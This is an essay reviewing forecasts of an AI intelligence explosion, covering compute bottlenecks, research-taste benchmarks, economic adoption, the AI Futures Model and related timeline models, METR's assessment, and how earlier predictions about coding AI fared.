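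This timetable is fragile, partly because it uses a *λ* of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers much more than doubles the rate of progress. Models of this kind usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Lowering *λ* to 1 while keeping *r* the same stretches the 17 months to about 23. The ninth doubling in the calculation also takes only two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more.

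*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) addresses that second problem. Most models treat feedback as instantaneous, but a company has to build each new AI before that AI can help build the next. Ord calls this delay the *generation time*. He shows that capability can't approach infinity at a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, if each new AI improved on the last by a larger factor. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, so three months isn't a hard minimum for the generation time. Ord's argument rules out infinite capability at a particular date more convincingly than it rules out several years of progress in a single year.

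Tadepalli objects to a different simplification in standard models, which treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. In his example, this would imply that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

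Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and from how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On his central figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The returns on capability are 3.45, well above the required 1, but the returns on efficiency are only 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while AI companies' research labour grew almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence.

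His results also suggest that better coding forecasts would do little to settle this dispute. In his model, knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45%.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

Neither Tadepalli's model nor Chan and colleagues' calculation includes the chips that researchers need for experiments. If ideas are useless until someone tests them on a large computer, millions of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting. This is also an objection to premise 3, the speed-up of AI progress, and the dispute over it is about how easily research labour can replace computing power.

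The measure is again σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which Kwa used for code and researchers' other work. If labour *L* and computing power *K* matter equally at the start, total research effort is

$$F = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The table shows what happens to research effort when a company gets far more AI labour but no more computing power for experiments.

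| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 4.5x | 5x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | no limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked to other industries. One study of American manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, low enough for a software-driven explosion to fizzle out. That figure may be too low for AI research, because an AI researcher who is short of chips can still think harder about which experiment to run, while a factory worker can do little without a machine.

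Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This suggested that the companies could easily replace one with the other, and gave a σ estimate of 2.58.

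But the companies' largest models were also growing, and bigger models may need bigger experiments. So Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The same observations now gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. One estimate puts AI research in the bottom row of the table and the other puts it in the top row.

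For the estimate near zero, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, though the two figures may define research differently.

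History provides a rougher test. A reply under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* notes that computing power for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, while research labour grew only about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If each were nearly useless without the other (a low σ), one of them should have held back progress. Someone using much slower computers could have used the same assumption to "prove" that today's chips would speed up AI research only about fourfold.

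That is a good argument against a strict limit on raw computing power. It doesn't rule out Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the models grew along with the computing power. A company with 1,000 times the chips and models 1,000 times as large can't run any more full-size experiments than before. More efficient software doesn't help either, since it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the final training run by the same factor.

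The dispute is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Researchers already use much smaller models to predict some results at full size, and AI might get better at making these predictions. But some methods that help a small model do little for a large one, and vice versa. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to learn from small experiments does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, but an ability that keeps improving would loosen the limit.

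A company could measure σ directly if it could randomly assign different amounts of labour and chips to its teams. Until one does, the computing objection remains a serious reason to doubt an explosion. It's a much weaker reason to doubt that research will speed up at all, since ten times the labour more than doubles research effort even when σ is 0.7.

### Research taste

Choosing better experiments is one way to compensate for a shortage of chips, so premise 2, that AI will match the best researchers' taste, also affects premise 3. Until recently, forecasters had little evidence on taste that didn't also measure coding. Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) that most benchmarks test software engineering and neglect how AI generates research ideas or decides which to pursue.

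*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills with a test of eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test may only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

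The measure of taste here is how much computing time a researcher saves. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2x. Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 2.3x and a 95% interval of 1.15x to 4.37x. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

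On this evidence, AI has already passed human experts at part of premise 2. But the models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Newer models reach a good result much sooner than older ones, but their final results are not much better. Reaching a good result sooner is valuable in itself to a company short of chips. Whether it eventually leads to better AI depends on how far the research can go, and progress on that measure has been steadier.

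The test also covers only the easier part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and deliberately made them quick to check. Because the test used a single chip, its results are weak evidence about experiments that occupy a large part of a data centre. People still supplied the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and models designed no useful evaluations for METR. AI seems to have become good at choosing the next experiment, but not yet at choosing which problem to work on.

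Cunningham and colleagues explain how this could produce a burst of progress that then runs out. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally expensive processes in training, making that process free would only halve the total cost. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Some of the easy improvements are also limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

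If AI doesn't learn to choose which problems to work on, premise 3 could hold for a year or two and then fail. If AI does learn this, fewer experiments would be wasted, which would also ease the shortage of computing power.

### Slow effects on the economy

Premise 5, that AI better than people at most work would transform the world, could be false even if the first four are true. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that AI's hardest problems limit its effect on growth. They pointed out that long-run growth in output per person in the leading economy had never exceeded 3% a year, despite electricity, computers and the internet.

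They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction. Because essays can't replace buildings, construction takes up a growing share of the economy, and total output might only double. This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy. The same thing can happen in science. If progress requires both reading papers and moving fluids between test tubes, the lab work still limits the pace of research even when an AI can read instantly.

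Ramani and Wang add that much expertise isn't written down. A detailed recipe and a good kitchen won't make a beginner a great cook, and an AI trained on text may have the same problem. They think it would have to learn many jobs by doing them, which is hard to arrange for jobs such as running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

Some of their technical doubts are out of date. They cited a warning that another tenfold increase in computing power would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and was impractical. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI companies were investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on those doubts. An Arjun Ramani at MIT, apparently the same person, co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which still treats bottlenecks as central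 but allows that a self-sustaining acceleration could begin in the near future.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on adoption. They regard AI as a normal technology that organisations will take decades to reorganise around, as factories did with electricity. Both contributed to a February 2026 paper on the reliability of AI agents, which Chan and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems still have many weaknesses. Poor reliability can slow adoption, since a hospital that can't rely on an AI has to keep people checking it.

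Businesses outside the AI industry have so far reported little change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers fit slow adoption well, but they are weak evidence about AI that could do most of their employees' work, because they concern tools that still fall well short of premise 4.

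*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead expects a burst of new technology to cause an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained rise in the rate at which industry expands. It estimates that labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development, and assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of other inputs. Under its formula, 1,000 times as much thinking, with everything else unchanged, would raise research effort about 126-fold (1,000 to the power 0.7). If the other 30% of the work were as hard to replace as pipetting in Ramani and Wang's example, the increase could never exceed 3.3-fold. The two sides can differ this much about AI's effects even if they agree on how good it will be, because they disagree about how far thinking can replace physical work.

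Even if adoption takes time, the believers can reasonably reply that a fixed delay of a few years between research and its practical results would only postpone faster technological progress. AI companies can also use AI in their own research before hospitals or factories adopt it. But slow adoption could still affect premise 3. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund much of their work with investors' money rather than revenue. If customers are slow to find uses for AI and investors lose patience, the companies will buy fewer chips and research will slow.

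Ramani and Wang's argument is strongest if AI can't do physical work. If AI research produces capable robots, construction and laboratory work would no longer be fixed limits, though someone would still have to build the robots and get permission to use them. Without such robots, AI could outperform people at every desk job and the economy might still grow much more slowly than AI's abilities improve.

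## Models that turn coding trends into dates

A forecaster has to quantify every step of the argument to turn coding trends into a date. The best-known attempt is the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. Its developers have revised their forecasts three times since, and in November 2026 they all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

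### From coding to feedback in three stages

The model tracks a company's *effective compute*, which is the computing power it uses for training multiplied by how efficiently its software uses that power. If a company triples its computing power and makes its software four times as efficient, its effective compute grows to 12 times what it was. More effective compute gives better AI, better AI does more of the research, and the research makes the software more efficient. The reported result is the spread of dates from many runs of this loop with different inputs.

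The AI Futures Project's model starts with coding. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that the project thinks an automated coder would have. In the model, the trend may slow if companies can't keep adding chips and staff at the current rate, and may accelerate if AI speeds up research or if longer horizons turn out to be easier to double.

The next stage, from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, centers on research taste. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it still has to wait for chips to run them. With better taste, it learns more from each experiment. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves afterward.

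In the last stage, AI does all the research, and the model calculates whether progress speeds up or slows down. Ideas get harder to find, but AI gets better at finding them. With Lifland's middle inputs, the first effect is stronger. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

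Progress can still be quick without that, because companies keep adding chips. In 26% of Lifland's simulations, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and in 43% it does so within three years. Superintelligence here means that, at nearly all cognitive work, the AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

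Kwa counted 33 inputs in the model. The authors say that only some are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons so far | Measured by METR |
| Current doubling time of the horizon | Estimated from METR's data, with some judgement |
| Growth in chips and staff | Past growth estimated, future growth projected |
| How fast research taste improves | Judged from how quickly AI passed through the human range at other skills |
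| How much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one | Judged, at about 4x |
| Horizon of an automated coder | Judged |
| Whether each doubling is easier than the last | Judged |

The model also needs an assumption about how far research labour can replace computing power. According to Kwa's note for METR, the model's middle estimate is equivalent to a σ of about 0.87, which implies a mild compute bottleneck. If labour and chips were equally important at the start and the supply of chips stayed fixed, research effort would be capped at about 100 times its present level.

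### The trouble with the time-horizon anchor

The last two rows of the table matter most for the date of an automated coder. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an AI to be an automated coder, or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years. Lifland and colleagues add that possibly no finite horizon would be enough.

Forecasters also disagree about how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow. They expect faster-than-exponential growth because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. But this argument doesn't establish when that would happen or how quickly the doubling time should shrink.

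A simple extrapolation shows how much these two choices matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for *n* doublings is

$$\text{months} = 4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{1 - 0.9}$$

| 80% horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
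|---|---|---|
| One work month | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| One work year | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three work years | March 2030 | July 2028 |
| 100 work years | late 2031 | late 2028 |

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the horizon chosen as the target for an automated coder moves the forecast date by more than three years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the choice moves the date by only one year, because that curve reaches infinity in June 2029 whatever the target. Someone sure of the second curve would hardly need to know which horizon an automated coder has, but nobody has good grounds for being sure of the curve's shape.

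The full model is just as sensitive. Kokotajlo's December forecast predicted an automated coder in 2029. When he assumed steady exponential growth instead and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034, or to 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent years. Kwa found that changing the one input that sets how quickly the doubling time shrinks could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

### titotal's critique

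In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the older model behind AI 2027, much of it about the same kind of curve. In titotal's view, little evidence supported the assumption that each doubling would take less time than the last, the curve fit METR's past data poorly, and it made the forecast almost independent of how good AI was at the time.

The formula above shows why the last objection is right. Suppose AI had started with a horizon 1,000 times shorter, so that it needed ten more doublings to reach a work year. Those doublings would delay the date by 40 months if each took four months, but by only about eight months if doubling times shrink as the model assumes. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on how capable AI is at the start.

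Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, and they awarded a $500 bounty. But they did not accept that the mistakes undermined their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also thought it had been reasonable to publish the model at that level of polish. Their defence has some force, because a rough model can support the claim that something might happen even if it can't support a particular month. Lifland hadn't taken the model's dates literally, and his own median was 2030 when the model gave December 2028.

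The authors later found bigger problems themselves. In December 2025 they reported that the old model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to software research, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it became a superhuman coder. With Lifland's middle inputs and shrinking doubling times, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. About two of the five added years came from a smaller effect of early automation. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and new estimates of the horizon trend and other inputs each added about a year.

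By the authors' own account, these improvements to the model changed their views more than the evidence that had come in since AI 2027.

### The uplift model

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if the data were available. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought they had enough data to try. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1x, so uplift minus one is the part that comes from AI. Starting from an uplift of 1.1x, repeatedly doubling that part gives uplifts of 1.2x, 1.4x, 1.8x and 2.6x.

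The simple version needs only three numbers:

$$\text{months} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{uplift of an automated coder} - 1}{\text{present uplift} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. Those take about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

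| What changes | Months | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (2x now, 5 months, 20x needed) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 32x needed | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of uplift target affects the forecast much less than the choice of time-horizon target does. The full AI Futures Model implies that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32x in the median case, and using that figure instead of 20x delays the forecast by less than four months. Nobody knows whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of a month or a century, but a range of 10x to 32x seems wide enough to cover most reasonable guesses about its uplift.

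The other two numbers in the table, 4x from Anthropic's staff survey and 1.2x from METR's follow-up trial, give dates for the automated coder that are 20 months apart. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise. His lower bound of 1.04x, which is METR's result for newly recruited programmers, would give spring 2030.

The doubling time relies even more on what Anthropic's staff say. They reported an uplift of 1.25x in one survey and 4x seven months later, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey was about Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date. Lifland and colleagues therefore used the date when Anthropic's long-run trend would have reached a model that good, which lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth had been slower.

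If staff always report three times the true gain, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is right. The doubling time is wrong if they exaggerate more than they used to, which could easily have happened at a company where everyone was excited about a new model. The formula also can't start from the 0.84x uplift that METR measured in its 2025 trial, because uplift minus one is then negative.

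### Revenue as an anchor

Lifland and colleagues added a third way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, based on the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an automated coder. They assume revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, because they expect Anthropic's recent tenfold growth to slow.

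Revenue is useful for forecasting because companies count it carefully and customers pay for what AI does in real work. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers instead of its own researchers. Forecasters must also guess how much revenue a company will have when it has an automated coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year and that guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date is wrong by about 15 months.

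The three anchors gave similar dates in August, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and all three feed into the same simulation of effective compute. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen what the simple uplift model predicted when he chose his inputs for it.

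### Kwa's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa built a model with eight inputs instead of 33, in about 15 hours. He thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to the time horizon, so he left the horizon out. The central quantity in his model is *f*, the share of AI research and development that AI can do. Software efficiency *S* grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

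*L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. People work only on what AI can't do, so when AI can do half the work, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and chips contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The share *f* follows an S-curve as effective compute grows:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^{v}}$$

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises from there.

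Kwa assumed that AI never does all the work, that its abilities grow no faster than exponentially unless chips or staff do, and that its output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. These assumptions push the date back, but the median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035 most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as today. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down.

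Kwa's model has the same growth law as the uplift model, though the two look very different. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, uplift is 1/(1 − *f*), and uplift minus one is *f*/(1 − *f*). On his S-curve, uplift minus one then doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate. At the start of 2026, his model has software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, uplift minus one doubles about every nine months with the middle value of his range for *v*, and the full range gives doubling times from roughly five to 14 months.

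Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end of what Kwa considered plausible. Kwa's target is also harder to reach, because 99% automation means an uplift of 100x and the target covers all research work, not just coding. The differences in doubling time and target explain most of the gap between 2028 and 2032. Using Kwa's higher estimate of Anthropic's uplift that summer, about 2.5x, would bring his date forward by less than a year, while a doubling time of five months would bring it forward by more than two years.

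Kwa acknowledges that most of his inputs are educated guesses too. He would have liked to test the model on older data, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost no data to test it on.

### How the authors' dates moved

Lifland recalls in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the AI 2027 scenario used roughly the timeline Kokotajlo considered most likely when the group started writing. By the end of 2025 both men expected longer timelines, but they have moved toward shorter ones since.

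| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

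The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR's new task set and newly tested models suggested that horizons were growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. This second change is a judgement about what the milestone requires, and with steady four-month doublings it brings the forecast forward by about six months.

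An August update added the uplift and revenue anchors. It also accounted for a company having to train a new model before it benefits from better software. Leaving this out had made the last stage too fast. Lifland's median moved only a little earlier, and Kokotajlo's moved several months earlier.

Most of the disagreement does not show up in the medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third author, did not reach 90% until January 2050, and Lifland not until October 2070. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for things the model might have missed.

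### What METR's assessment changed

The November revision came five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more in November 2026.

This forecast uses the same model but keeps only the simulations that match METR's November estimate. In those simulations, AI had automated research unusually fast, and it usually continued to do so. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, only three months away. The median moved later when simulations also had to show a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because those that matched only the November estimate had typically been accelerating even faster.

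They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
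| Tom Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The straight-line extrapolation of taste is the most interesting of these because it assumes only that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, without speeding up research any further. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs moves the result from July to September. If the recent pace is real, a date around the end of 2027 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

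After considering all of this, every author thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Lifland's median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher had moved by about three years in three months.

### How far to trust the 2027 date

The authors named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. Their figure of a 1.7x speed-up from AI depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that there is much less public evidence for that guess than for the acceleration itself. If the overall acceleration were 1.4x, as some other analyses suggest, the same 80% share would mean a speed-up from AI of only 1.3x.

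Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is far more alarmed, agreed that people badly needed more and better evidence.

Filtering a model's simulations to match new data is also odd when the model has just failed to predict that data. Suppose AI is speeding up progress by 1.7x in four out of 100 simulations, and METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 5% if it weren't. METR's report would then raise the chance that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 33%. A forecaster who trusts the model should therefore keep many of the slower simulations, while one who doesn't has little reason to believe what the few surviving simulations predict for February.

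The percentages for METR are invented, and someone who trusts METR's staff more will get a higher answer. But the authors treat the model as wrong and haven't worked out why. They describe their search for the fault as highly preliminary, and published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. The simpler extrapolations support their conclusion better than the filtered model does.

Nearly all of these five extrapolations use recent records from Anthropic, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The reported-uplift method and one version of the index-points method also rely on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. The taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and inherits some of its judgements. If Anthropic's progress since late 2025 was partly catching up, several of the dates will move later together.

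Tom Davidson's toy model adds even less, because it gives a date for superintelligence only on the condition that AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips, which is one of the main things people disagree about. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. He updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after that. METR's findings convinced him that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought. But he learned little from them about whether a shortage of chips would eventually limit what that labour could achieve, and he thinks either outcome is still possible.

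Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely confirmed METR's findings, has also become more cautious. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training. If he is right, that part of the acceleration came from buying chips, and a better AI researcher won't automatically add to it.

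He also objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as just another stretch of AI research. METR's report contains nothing that should change the minds of people who expect this step to be slow. This objection weakens the 35% to 65% figures much more than it weakens the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies went ahead at full speed and had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His forecast differs only slightly from the AI Futures Project's. He had expected fast progress before METR's report came out, and he thinks many people are now making changes to their forecasts they should have made months earlier.

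Naam's estimate leaves a much larger gap. He estimated the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes, while Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder in April was one work year. Closing that gap takes almost 13 doublings, which would take until early 2031 at four months each. The uplift methods mostly avoid this problem, because an agent that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time. But an uplift of 20x means that people do at most 5% of the old coding work, so agents would still have to be reliable enough for someone to leave the other 95% to them.

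The authors' recent forecasts also all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They adopted this rule in August, after noticing that some of them had been allowing for a slowdown and others hadn't. The rule makes the forecasts clearer but harder to compare with other people's. For example, someone who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should put the overall chance at 45%. The authors are also calling for a pause, and if they get one, events in 2027 won't show whether their model was right.

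## How forecasters weigh the trends, and how well they have done

Many forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and the share of code that AI would write can now be checked against results, though it is too early to tell whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027.

### Early predictions about coding AI

In August 2021, a month after OpenAI published Codex, Daniel Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote that by 2026 AI assistants would "finally work for various serious economic tasks", though the world economy would not yet be growing any faster. Both predictions have held up. If anything, he was a little slow on coding, since Claude Code was already bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). He wrongly expected the assistants to grow out of AI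 that had learned to play the board game Diplomacy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the story a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. That description seems fair, though the blog's author helped write AI 2027 and so isn't a neutral judge.

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made predictions for the end of 2025 that were more accurate for coding than for office work in general. He predicted that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps by itself, though not the most complex ones. AI could design and code at least simple apps by then, but whether it could distribute them is more doubtful, because that involves accounts, payments and other people. Ngo also expected AI to beat any human at any computer task that an office worker can do in ten minutes. That was wrong. The best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld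 at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

AI academics expected coding ability to improve much more slowly than it did. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2021 as the year AI could write Python code for textbook algorithms such as quicksort, a method of sorting lists, whereas experts had forecast 2026. Academics who answered a similar question in 2022 forecast about 2027, although Codex had already been out for a year when they answered.

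### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (between June and September 2025) and essentially all of it within a year. Whether he was right depends on whose code is counted.

| Whose code | When | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | autumn 2025 | probably more than half |
| Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code | December 2025 | all |
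| Anthropic's staff | May 2026 | more than 80% |

Cherny's figure comes from a post that Zvi (2026) quotes in *AI #149*. Cherny said he had merged 259 changes in 30 days, adding about 40,000 lines and removing 38,000, and that Claude had written every line. He is far from a typical programmer for this purpose. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the autumn figure in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and he thought the share was higher for throwaway scripts. He concluded that the prediction had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. *2025 in AI predictions* also scores it as false.

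If "code" means all the code that people write for a living, Amodei's prediction was far off. If it means only Anthropic's code, the prediction came true most of a year late. Even a correct prediction would have been a poor guide to productivity, because Anthropic's employees were reporting speed-ups of only 20% to 40% when Claude was probably writing most of their code.

### How Cotra's forecast went wrong

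On 14 January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

By early March she thought this forecast was much too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she reviewed the arithmetic behind it. Horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, and at that rate a five-hour horizon grows to about 16 hours in a year. In her head she had rounded the rate to two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and then added four hours in case the recent trend was faster.

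She could have used either of two steeper slopes. She also noticed that she had extrapolated from January, although Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, so her extrapolation was five weeks too short. The last column below corrects for that.

| Slope | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from January | Counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
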